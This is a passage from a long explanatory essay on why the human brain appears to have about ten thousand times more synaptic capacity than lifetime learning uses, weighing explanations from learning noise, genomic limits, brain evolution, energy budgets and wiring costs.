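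The learning rule changed the weights in roughly the right direction, with errors added to imitate a brain's imperfect feedback. Larger student networks learned faster and ended up more accurate. But when each synapse also fluctuated at random, performance improved with size only up to a point and then got worse.

A network has a best size because these two kinds of error change differently as it grows. An error in the learning rule moves the whole network in a wrong direction. In a larger network, the same movement is spread over more synapses, and the damage falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of synapses. Raman and O'Leary compare this to walking down a mountain in fog. A walker who can feel only the slope underfoot does better on smooth ground, and redundant connections smooth the ground. But random fluctuations arise separately in every synapse, so their total variance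 grows in proportion to N.

When the learning rule's errors are much larger than its useful changes, the formula for the best size reduces to approximately

N = Tγ₂²/γ₃²

T is the time between rounds of feedback, γ₂ measures the learning rule's errors, and γ₃ measures the fluctuation of a single synapse. In one set of simulations, T was 1 and γ₂ was 1.5. With these values, the formula gives a best size of about 900 synapses when γ₃ is 0.05, and 2,500 when γ₃ is 0.03.

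According to this theory, the best size for a network is larger when its learning rule is worse. The brain may therefore have some of its surplus synapses because its learning rules are inaccurate. In principle, this could explain the whole surplus, since a hundredfold increase in γ₂ would raise the best size ten-thousandfold.

However, nobody knows the actual values for a brain, and the largest student in these tests had only 120 neurons in its middle layer. Real synapses also seem rather unstable. Raman and O'Leary note in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* that connections in many brain circuits change substantially over hours to days, and that most of this change continues without any learning. If much of it is random, the best size is smaller than it would be with steadier synapses.

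### Spare parts for an unreliable brain

An older explanation for why the brain has so many neurons is that they are noisy and sometimes die, so the brain needs spares. Some simulations support this. *When Response Variability Increases Neural Network Robustness to Synaptic Noise* found that moderate damage to synapses caused only small errors in networks with many more neurons than stimuli to classify. The simulated networks in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* also became more accurate and robust as they gained neurons.

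Averaging out noise could require many synapses. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten needs 1,306 spikes to convey its strength precisely. To convey it faster, a brain could store the same strength in 1,306 synapses and send one spike to each. That would account for three of the four orders of magnitude. If the brain only needed to tell a large synapse from a small one, say to within 50 per cent, 36 synapses would be enough.

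In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister argue that neurons are too reliable for this explanation to work. Even deep in a monkey's cortex, a single neuron can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the whole monkey can. Some apparent noise may also be a signal about something the experimenter can't control, such as an itch on the monkey's head.

They find little evidence of spare neurons either, even in primates, which are much harder to replace than flies. But the blindness that a small stroke can cause is weaker evidence against spare neurons than they suggest. It is evidence against a distant backup, but not against averaging among neighbouring neurons, because a stroke kills all the neurons in a patch of cortex and neighbouring copies would die together.

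A better objection to the averaging argument is that a neuron doesn't need identical copies to reduce noise. A cortical neuron adds up thousands of inputs, and their independent errors partly cancel even if every synapse stores something different. Reliable behaviour may therefore need far fewer than 1,306 synapses for each stored strength. A reserve against damage would explain even less of the surplus, probably no more than a factor of two.

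Byrnes suggests that the brain may duplicate knowledge without having spare synapses. Each synapse calculates with what it stores, so a piece of knowledge used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses, all of them in use. That would also explain three of the four orders of magnitude. But the figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, and Byrnes doesn't explain in detail which calculations outside the visual cortex would need so many copies.

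## What does the way evolution searches explain?

The extra synapses may do very little and exist only because of how evolution changes brains, whereas in the explanations so far they do something useful. Evolution can alter a brain only by altering the genome, which makes some changes much easier than others.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and carries two bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* treats this as a vast overestimate of the genome's information about the brain, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all of those genes are active in the brain. Even the full 0.8 gigabytes would provide only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

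A worm's genome, by contrast, is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* allow about 91,000 possible connections, so a table with a yes or no for each would take 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold about 2,000 such tables. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated the size of a similar table for a human. Specifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so 10^14 synapses would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. This figure is somewhat too high, because most axons reach only a small part of the brain. But even at 10 bits per synapse, the table would be more than 100,000 times too large for the genome.

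The genome must therefore contain rules that growing cells apply many times. Development can't work from a look-up table, as *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) stresses. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, can build a grid of any size. Under other rules, an axon connects only to cells with a certain molecule on their surface.

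This gap is separate from the ten-thousandfold surplus, which already counts the whole genome as part of what a person holds. But the small genome restricts what evolution can adjust. A mutation can change how many synapses a type of neuron grows, but it can't remove just the idle synapses among 100 trillion.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck. He points to how much animals can do before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. The wiring behind such behaviour must come from the genome, so a short set of rules can evidently produce complex abilities.

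Zador suggests that the bottleneck may even be useful. Short rules can't record every detail of the ancestors' surroundings, so they tend to capture what is generally true, much as a simple curve can't fit every error in the data. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so the human genome could have been bigger. This is weak evidence, because most of the DNA in very large genomes is repetitive. Selection also has to remove harmful mutations at every useful base, which may limit how many instructions a species can maintain, however much DNA it has.

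Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). One network, the "phenotype", performs a task. A much smaller one, the "genome", generates the phenotype's weights. Each neuron in the phenotype has a label made of binary digits, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark real neurons. The genome network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

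The researchers trained the phenotype briefly on its task, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights. The genome network's imperfect copy became the phenotype's starting weights for the next cycle. After 500 cycles in the image tasks, they measured how well a newly generated phenotype performed before it was trained.

| Task | Weights in the phenotype | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after ordinary training |
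|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | nearly the full score | full score |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,100 | 4.9-fold | nearly the full score | full score |

A network with random weights scores about 10 per cent on either image task, which is chance. The digit network's accuracy also fell to chance when the researchers shuffled its generated weights, so the genome network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes.

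Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. Without it, the simulated cheetah often found odd ways to earn its reward, such as sliding along on its back. The compressed versions ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger. But compression did not generally speed up learning. In the photograph task, the compressed networks started with a higher score, then improved along the same curve as the uncompressed ones.

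Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biologically unrealistic. In it, the phenotype's learning in one generation directly changes the genome of the next, whereas real genomes change by mutation and selection. They also optimised both networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and evolution has no such calculation to guide it. The experiments therefore show that short genomes for these tasks exist, but not that evolution could find them.

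The experiments show how a huge connectome could contain very little information, but they don't show that a smaller connectome would be enough. The genome network only describes the phenotype and can't do its job. The roughly 2,000 numbers in the digit genome must generate 636,000 weights before there is a network that can read digits. Pruning, by contrast, produces a smaller network that still works. The compression factors, at two or three orders of magnitude, therefore can't be counted as explaining any of the brain's surplus of four orders of magnitude.

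They also illustrate how little extra information a genome needs to specify a bigger brain. In the simplest version of the scheme, doubling the number of neurons adds one binary digit to each label. A network with a hundred times as many neurons, and ten thousand times as many possible connections, needs labels only seven digits longer.

### Why it is easier to enlarge a brain than to redesign it

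Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which first multiply and then produce neurons. If all the progenitors divide once more before making neurons, the number of neurons can double. Thirteen or fourteen extra doublings would multiply the number by about ten thousand.

Humans are the only living apes with the gene ARHGAP11B, which affects this process. It arose from a partial copy of an older gene and increases the number of progenitor cells in the developing cortex. In 2020 researchers reported that marmoset fetuses carrying the human gene grew a larger neocortex with folds, although a marmoset's cortex is normally almost smooth.

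Extra growth also gave primates more neurons than the same growth would have given most mammals. Herculano-Houzel's cell counts indicate that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times heavier, while a rodent brain is about 35 times heavier because its neurons get bigger. The human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle compared with a mouse's.

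It is harder for a mutation to improve a particular mental procedure than to enlarge the brain. Someone who discovers how to add the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs doesn't pass the method on through her genes. A mutation could change the learning rule that helped her discover it, but that rule probably operates in many synapses, so the change might also affect how she learns faces or keeps her balance. An extra round of cell division adds brain tissue without changing the existing learning rules.

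When one part of the brain grows, other parts may grow too. *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995), by Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington, analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores. The size of the whole brain predicted the sizes of its parts very well, and the parts whose neurons form latest grew most as brains got bigger. Suppose one structure finishes after ten rounds of cell division and another after twenty. If a mutation makes development last a tenth longer, the first gets one extra round and doubles, while the second gets two and quadruples. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for any one ability would most likely enlarge the whole brain apart from the parts that handle smell.

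This idea, known as "late equals large", could explain why people have brain tissue that selection never favoured for its own sake. It remains disputed, and the rival view is that brain regions can evolve independently. Willemet (2020), in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, distinguishes the observed correlation from the claim that selection on one part necessarily changes the rest. According to *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures*, the two main theories rely on the same mammalian data. *Exploring Larval Axolotl Brain Development* finds support for both in axolotls, and mentions fish whose ability to sense electric fields changed along with the size of particular brain regions.

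Competition between functions also seems to affect the sizes of brain regions. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, evolved artificial networks for different mixtures of tasks. Parts that keep an orderly map of the senses, as in vision and touch, grew at the expense of parts that handle smell and memory. Across mammals, the neocortex likewise tends to be larger where the limbic system, which includes regions for smell and memory, is smaller. If evolution can change the relative sizes of regions this way, a surplus in one region is harder to dismiss as a side effect of growth in another.

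Even if Finlay and Darlington are entirely right, by-product growth probably explains little of the surplus. Humans have about two and a half times as many neurons as other great apes. If all the extra neurons were a by-product, and synapses increased in proportion, they would account for 0.4 of the surplus's four orders of magnitude. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so by-product growth could explain three orders of magnitude only if nearly all the growth beyond a mouse-sized brain were useless.

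A shared building plan might explain more of the brain's apparent excess capacity. The prefrontal and visual areas of the cortex have similar cell types and layouts, although the visual areas process millions of signals at once while the prefrontal cortex seems to process a few slowly changing variables. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, find it hard to believe that such similar tissue does such different work. If the genome specifies one general-purpose type of cortex, areas that do simple work may have circuits suited to much harder work. Nobody knows how much smaller a purpose-built prefrontal cortex could be.

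### Thought as a kind of navigation

Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain's early history also explains why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food and away from predators. Such an animal can smell the water only where it is and has to choose one direction to move in, so it gains nothing from working out several routes at once from other places.

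Zheng and Meister propose that human thinking reuses the brain's design for navigation to move through a space of abstract concepts. Parts of the cerebellum connect to the prefrontal cortex and contribute to thinking as well as movement. Memory champions often memorize items by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing each item along the route. To Zheng and Meister, this looks like a way of fitting an unnatural task into a brain designed for navigation.

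An inherited limit of this kind could explain much of the surplus. If people could pursue a thousand trains of thought at once and learn 10 bits per second from each, the most they could learn in a lifetime would rise to 3 × 10^13 bits. The connectome's capacity would then be only about 17 times that amount.

The evidence for the proposal is thin, though. Memory champions' use of imaginary walks shows that people have good spatial memories, but not that navigation keeps thinking serial. Working on one thing at a time may also still be useful, because humans have one body and usually have to choose one action. Zheng and Meister say that their account doesn't settle how the brain's circuits enforce the limit. The account also doesn't explain why evolution kept adding synapses to a brain that could take in so little.

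### How good an optimiser is evolution?

People draw opposite conclusions from the brain's evolutionary origin. One view is that the brain's software is probably wasteful, because evolution keeps whatever helps an animal reproduce now and can't pass through a worse design for a thousand generations to reach a better one. It also never selected people for doing science. Modern humans have existed for only about 12,000 generations, assuming 300,000 years and 25 years per generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes, called abstract thought "a new trick" that people have not yet mastered. He thought it seems difficult only because we are so bad at it.

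The opposite view is that seemingly wasteful brain tissue probably has a use we haven't found. Brains use a lot of energy, and some animals' brains shrink when food is scarce. Evolution has been optimising nervous systems for more than 500 million years, with a vast number of animals in each generation. If mutations could reduce the number of synapses without doing harm, selection would have had plenty of opportunity to favour them.

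Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, takes a middle position. He thinks that neural hardware is close to its physical limits, but that the mind's multi-step procedures are younger and have a far larger space of possible designs, so evolution has had less chance to perfect them. In later online discussions he put more weight on the continuity between hardware and software, arguing that efficient hardware is evidence for efficient software because the same process produced both. Critics replied that people differ greatly in ability, which would be odd if human mental software were close to the best possible. Cannell answered that people also differ in hardware and experience, and that evolution often maintains variety.

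Cannell's distinction between old and new is useful, but it doesn't do much to explain spare storage. Many learned procedures are recent, and people pass them on through culture. A poor one, such as a bad method of long division, wastes effort but doesn't leave trillions of synapses empty. The brain's learning rules are probably much older, since other mammals learn with similar synapses. If those rules make storage inefficient, evolution has had a long time to improve them.

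A long search can still produce a wasteful result if it can reach only certain designs. Evolution can adjust a rule for growing synapses until no small change to it improves survival. But the best single rule may give some regions many more synapses than they need, and no available mutation may correct one region without damaging another. So 500 million years of evolution are good evidence that the easily reached savings have already been made, but much weaker evidence about designs that would require many genes to change together.

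The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would serve human purposes almost as well or better. Engineers who can buy more electricity don't have to make a mind run on as little energy as the brain uses.

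Zador disagrees, arguing that people want AI to match a very specific set of human abilities. A plane flies faster and higher than any bird but can't dive into the water for a fish, and he expects a machine that can do what we do will have to follow the brain's design principles. This is a good objection to designs that match only some human abilities. But it doesn't show that the machine needs as many connections as the brain, since two networks can follow the same principles at very different sizes.

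### What could separate the two views?

If evolution has optimised old abilities, such as vision and movement, but not new ones, such as mathematics and chess, artificial systems should need much less capacity than the brain for the new abilities, and reductions should be harder to achieve for the old ones. If evolution has optimised both, similar reductions should be hard to achieve for either, at least in systems that learn from as little experience and recover from damage as well as a person does.

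AI's development so far fits Moravec's side of this comparison better. Zador wrote in 2019 that matching a mouse was a sensible step towards matching a human, because language and reason might be fairly easy once AI had that foundation. Language models have since learned to write, program and solve hard mathematical problems without matching a mouse at moving through the world. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which already contained the results of human thought, so their success doesn't show how much capacity a person would need to learn the same things unaided.

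Comparing species could test this more directly. If the surplus is a by-product of growth, it should increase with brain size, even between animals that learn similar amounts in similar lifetimes. If the extra synapses help animals learn, the surplus should increase with how much a species has to learn. By rough figures, the fruit fly's surplus falls to less than twofold when its genome is included. This fits either prediction, because flies have small brains and learn little. A better test would compare two mammals with similar lives but very different numbers of synapses, which would require measuring how much each learns.

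## Do energy and wiring costs favour many, rarely used connections?

A larger brain may evolve easily, but it needs more energy. The adult human brain is about 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, and in infants it uses closer to 50 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Sterling and Laughlin argue in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015) that large brains emerged from the same natural selection as small ones, so we should expect "nothing superfluous" in them. If they are right, selection should have removed idle tissue long ago, and the apparent surplus must be either a counting error or useful.

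But the need to save energy can also make a brain larger. If using a connection takes far more energy than maintaining it, the most energy-efficient brain for a given job may have many connections that are silent most of the time.

### What the brain spends its energy on

A resting neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by continually pumping out sodium ions. When a spike travels along an axon, or a synapse passes on a signal, more sodium flows in and the pumps have to remove it. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, so researchers can estimate how much energy each process uses by counting ions.

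Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated that spikes use 47 per cent of the signalling energy in rodents, the currents that synapses set off in receiving neurons use 34 per cent, and maintaining the resting voltage uses 13 per cent. They assumed, based on squid, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium it needs. Neurons in the mammalian cortex turned out to let in only 24 per cent more than the minimum. With that correction, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, put spikes at 21 per cent, synaptic currents at 50 per cent and the resting voltage at 20 per cent. These shares exclude upkeep, such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons, which accounts for a quarter to half of the brain's total energy use.

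Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the 2001 figures to the larger neurons of the human cortex. Each spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat, yet a gram of human cortex uses glucose at only a third of the rat's rate. Lennie estimates that about half of the cortex's energy goes on upkeep, 38 per cent on maintaining resting voltages and only 13 per cent on spikes and their effects. That 13 per cent is enough for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 spikes per second would take more than the whole body uses. When Lennie set all the uncertain quantities to values that reduced the energy per spike, the sustainable average rose only to 0.94. The later correction for mammalian spikes would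 reduce the energy per spike by about a quarter and raise the average from 0.16 to about 0.22.

The budgets differ on how much energy a silent brain would use. By Lennie's figures, 87 per cent of the cortex's energy use would continue if no neuron fired. Howarth and colleagues' figures imply 40 per cent, mainly because they assume that neurons fire four times a second. *The restless brain* cites estimates that signalling takes 60 to 80 per cent of the brain's energy, but warns that their basis is uncertain. It also reports that performing a task often adds less than 5 per cent to the brain's energy use. On any of these estimates, idle tissue uses less energy than active tissue, but still a substantial amount.

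*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that a synapse in the primate cortex uses an average of 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would need about 3 watts of glucose energy, out of the roughly 20 watts the whole brain uses. A synapse that never passes on a signal uses much less energy, but the body still has to build it, maintain it and make room for it.

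Selection can act on very small energy savings. Suppose a mutation harmlessly cuts the brain's energy use by 1 per cent, and so the body's by 0.2 per cent. If its carriers have 0.2 per cent more surviving offspring as a result, that advantage is about 40 times the level below which chance outweighs selection. That level is roughly 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals, or 0.005 per cent for N = 10,000, a common estimate for ancestral humans. The objection that selection would remove idle tissue is therefore serious, provided that suitable mutations occur.

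### How far costs shrink brains

Mexican cavefish live in permanent darkness and have lost their eyes. In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated that eyes and the brain tissue for vision would use about 15 per cent of a one-gram fish's resting energy. Some island mammals also evolved smaller brains. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on Majorca without large predators, had a brain about half the size of those of mainland relatives with similar body size.

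Breeding experiments can show both the benefits and the drawbacks of larger brains. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that two generations of selection on guppies had produced lines that differed by about 9 per cent in brain size relative to body size. The larger-brained females did better at a numerical learning task, but the larger-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

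These animals are good evidence that selection acts on differences in brain size of a few tens of per cent or less. It would be odd if selection could do this but left the human brain thousands of times larger than it needed to be. But the animals don't show that selection can remove individual idle synapses, since the cavefish lost a whole sensory system and the guppies' brains grew or shrank overall.

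Selection may also have limited the number of synapses per neuron. Neurons in the visual cortex have fewer synapses in primates than in mice, according to a 2021 study by Wildenberg and colleagues reported by UChicago News. A model described by Argonne National Laboratory might explain this. It accounts for the energy a network uses to send spikes and to build and maintain synapses. In the simulations, networks with more neurons could support fewer synapses per neuron. Human neurons also save energy by having far fewer ion channels than expected for their size, according to MIT News, because every channel adds to the work of the ion pumps.

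According to *Information Thermodynamics*, the brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, so each extra neuron seems to add as much energy use as the last. A large brain can be energy-efficient only if its extra neurons save energy somewhere else.

### A code that saves energy needs more neurons

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, showed how extra neurons could save energy. Treat each neuron as a switch that is active with probability p and silent otherwise. If the neurons are independent, each carries this many bits at any moment:

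H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is largest when p is one half, at one bit per neuron. Engineers who wanted the most information from a fixed number of neurons would therefore keep half of them active. But suppose a silent neuron costs one unit of energy and an active one costs r extra units. The average cost is then 1 + rp, and the number of bits per unit of energy is

H(p) / (1 + rp)

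To find the best value of p, we set the derivative to zero, which gives

(1 + rp) log₂((1 − p)/p) = rH(p)

When we write out H(p) and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, this becomes log p = (1 + r) log(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)^(1 + r)

If activity uses no extra energy, r is zero and the best p is one half. As r rises, the best p falls. The table gives the number of neurons and the energy needed to carry 1,000 bits.

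| Extra cost of an active neuron (r) | Best active fraction (p) | Bits per neuron | Neurons needed | Energy needed | Energy with half the neurons active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 1,600 | 4,100 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 4,800 | 20,600 | 51,000 |

In the last row, a network of 4,800 mostly silent neurons does the same work as 1,000 frequently active ones, using 40 per cent of the energy. Removing the silent neurons and making the rest fire more often would more than double energy use, even though someone who counted only active neurons might think almost all of the network was superfluous.

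Real neurons seem to be close to the last row. Lennie defines a strong signal as ten spikes in a fifth of a second, which uses more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting voltage over the same period. He puts the best active fraction at about 3 per cent. But this leaves out the energy for upkeep, which silent neurons also need. If we divide all the energy the cortex doesn't use for spikes among its neurons, r falls to about 45. The best active fraction is then about 6 per cent, and the network needs about three times as many neurons as a dense code, rather than five times as many.

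If each neuron kept the usual number of synapses, five times as many neurons would have about five times as many synapses. An energy-saving code could therefore account for about 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude of the surplus, out of four. For it to account for the full ten-thousandfold surplus, r would have to be over two million, far more than any estimate from the energy budgets.

The brain may be sparser than this optimum. Lennie calculates that the cortex's energy supply allows only one neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at the same time. If 3 per cent of neurons were active in each working region, less than a tenth of the cortex could work at once, so large areas would have to take turns. Lennie suggests that attention may partly be a way of managing this. If the whole cortex used a single code with one neuron in 312 active, each neuron would carry 0.031 bits and the code would need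 32 times as many neurons as a dense one, which would account for 1.5 orders of magnitude. But by the formula, having fewer neurons and using them more would use less energy, so saving energy alone cannot explain such extreme sparseness.

The formula also assumes that the aim is to maximise bits per unit of energy. Balasubramanian et al. (2001), in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, argue that this suits an animal that is exploring, whereas an animal that needs information immediately, such as a gazelle that has just heard a lion, should get as much as it can from the power it has. Attwell and Laughlin also predict a fairly sparse code, but with a looser limit of up to 15 per cent of neurons active at once.

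### Why small, unreliable synapses are a good use of space

A larger synapse can store its strength more precisely because noise affects it less. In *Optimal Information Storage in Noisy Synapses under Resource Constraints* (2006), Varshney, Sjöström and Chklovskii asked how a brain should divide a limited volume among synapses to store the most information. They wanted to explain why typical synapses are noisy, why their strengths vary widely and why most pairs of neurons have no connection.

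Under the standard formula for a noisy signal, a synapse stores ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose, for illustration, that S equals the synapse's volume in suitable units. A synapse of 15 units then stores 2 bits, while 15 synapses of one unit each store half a bit apiece, or 7.5 bits in total. Storing one more bit in a single synapse requires making it about four times as large, whereas adding a second synapse of the same size doubles the storage for twice the volume.

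Wiring limits how small the best synapse can be, because each synapse needs a piece of axon and dendrite to connect it. Suppose this wiring takes up 3 units of space per synapse. In 36 units, we could fit two synapses of 15 units, storing 4 bits in total; six of 3 units, storing 6 bits; or nine of 1 unit, storing 4.5 bits. The 3-unit synapses store the most in total, at one bit each, which is near the low end of the estimates from microscope measurements.

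This is a good explanation for why the brain has so many imprecise synapses instead of fewer precise ones, but it doesn't explain why the brain needs so much capacity. The ten-thousandfold surplus is a ratio of bits to bits, so it would be just as large if a tenth as many synapses provided the same capacity. If anything, the result makes the surplus more puzzling, because evolution would have used the brain's volume very efficiently to provide storage that people hardly use.

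Ingrosso found that even a model neuron that stores as much as it can leaves some of its synapses silent. Brunel, Hakim and colleagues, in *Optimal information storage and the distribution of synaptic weights*, calculated the best possible weights for a perceptron with only excitatory synapses. More than half of the synapses were silent, and the share grew when the memories had to be more reliable. Adding the silent synapses to a count of working ones raises the total by only a little over a factor of two.

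### Short wires and slow signals

According to Sterling and Laughlin, the cost of signalling rises disproportionately as the rate of information rises. An axon's diameter has to increase in proportion to its spike rate, but its volume and energy use rise with the square of the diameter. If ten thin axons carrying 10 spikes per second each replace one thick axon carrying 100, each thin axon has a tenth of the diameter and a hundredth of the volume, so all ten together take up a tenth of the space. This favours many slow neurons over a few fast ones, although the saving stops at some point because an axon can't be infinitely thin and every additional neuron needs a cell body.

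Long-distance wiring has the opposite effect and limits the number of connections. If every neuron connected to every other, the number of wires would grow with the square of the number of neurons, N². Each wire would have to cross a good part of the brain's width, L, so the wires would fill a volume proportional to N²L. They have to fit into a brain whose volume is proportional to L³, so L must grow in proportion to N. Doubling the number of neurons would then double the brain's width and make its volume eight times larger.

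Brains limit the amount of wiring they need by making most connections locally and only a few over long distances. According to *Making BREAD*, two distant neurons in the cortex are very unlikely to be directly connected, yet a signal can travel between them in a few steps. Even so, white matter, which consists of long-distance axons, makes up about half of the human brain.

Measurements of energy use support the same conclusion. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separate the energy neurons use to combine inputs from the energy they use to send the results elsewhere. An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. The ratio depends on what one counts as computation, and Levy and Calvert count synaptic transmission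 as communication.

If sending a spike uses a lot of energy and combining inputs uses little, a neuron should combine many inputs before it fires. Levy and Calvert give two predictions of how many synaptic signals a neuron needs in order to fire, 2,000 and 2,500. This is one of the few calculations in which saving energy favours thousands of synapses per neuron. We can't convert it into a share of the surplus, though, because it doesn't estimate how much information each synapse has to store. A synapse might contribute usefully to the sum while storing much less than its maximum.

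### Why a brain has to copy its circuits

A convolutional network can use the same weights all over a photograph because the chip can fetch them from memory each time. In a brain, the strength of a synapse is a physical property of the contact between two particular neurons. Other neurons can't use it, so detecting edges everywhere in the visual field requires a separate circuit for each place.

Neurons are too slow for the brain to process every patch of a scene with one central edge detector. If one circuit did the work of all 10,000 modules in the first visual area and spent 10 milliseconds on each patch, processing a single glance would take 100 seconds. Carrying the patches to the shared circuit and the results back would also require a lot of long wiring.

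Weight sharing takes extra energy in computers too, although they can draw enough power for it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a graphics chip would use about 3,000 joules per simulation step to read every weight of a brain-sized network across 3 centimetres of wire, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second. The brain keeps its weights in place and moves only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights. Copying circuits takes more synapses but saves communication, which uses more energy.

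AlexNet shows roughly how many extra synapses a network could need if it can't share weights. Its convolutional layers reuse about 2.3 million weights across some 660 million connections, so without sharing they would need nearly 300 times as many synapses as they have weights. For the whole network the factor is only about 12, because most of its weights are in other layers, which don't share them. If all 10,000 modules of the primary visual cortex did exactly the same job, having to copy the same weights into each module would explain a ten-thousandfold surplus of synapses there.

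Copies could explain the whole brain's surplus, however, only if they made up nearly all of its synapses. If 90 per cent of synapses were necessary copies, a ten-thousandfold surplus would fall only to a thousandfold, and if 99 per cent were, it would fall to a hundredfold. Hearing, touch and movement also use orderly maps in which similar circuits repeat, so copying probably extends well beyond vision. It is the best explanation so far for the surplus in sensory areas, but it is speculative for the rest of the brain, because nobody has shown that regions for language or planning repeat one stored procedure thousands of times.

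### Is neural hardware already near its physical limits?

If the brain's components were very wasteful, we might suspect that its connectome is wasteful too. The usual benchmark is a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. The memory estimate of 10^9 bits came from a different Landauer, the psychologist Thomas Landauer.

Rolf Landauer's limit is the least heat that erasing one bit of information can release. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. After erasure it has only one, whichever it held before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings must gain some by absorbing heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

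Neurons use far more energy than this. Schreiber et al. (2002) cite measurements showing that sending one bit across a synapse in a blowfly's eye takes over 100,000 ATP molecules, about 3 million times the limit. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) start from the observation that a neuron appears to use more than 10^8 times the limit, and attribute 99.998 per cent of that energy to communication. By simple division, that would leave computation at about 2,000 times the limit. But Levy and Calvert, who calculate it differently, put computation alone at 10^8 times the limit.

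In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the simple limit is the wrong comparison because it applies only if the erasure is extremely slow or fails half of the time. Fast, reliable operations need more energy. He also assumes that the multiplication at each synapse needs up to 8 bits of precision. An analogue device of that precision needs about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise. At the brain's rate of synaptic events, these multiplications would use between 0.1 and 1 watt.

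Cannell adds a similar estimate for the energy used by wiring. He pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile has to receive a bit and pass it on, which uses an amount of energy related to Landauer's limit. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, which matches the wiring in real computer chips. For all the brain's axons and dendrites, he gets up to about 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the practical limit.

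In a 2023 online contest to check these claims, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one commenter pointed out that a single synaptic signal involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions, all of which the cell later has to pump back. The commenter couldn't see how this could be within a factor of a thousand of the best possible energy efficiency. Cannell replied that a synapse also has to store its weight, multiply by it and update it, and that the particles provide the necessary precision. That answer depends on how much precision the brain needs. If typical synapses store only one or two bits, as some of the microscope measurements suggest, much less energy might be enough.

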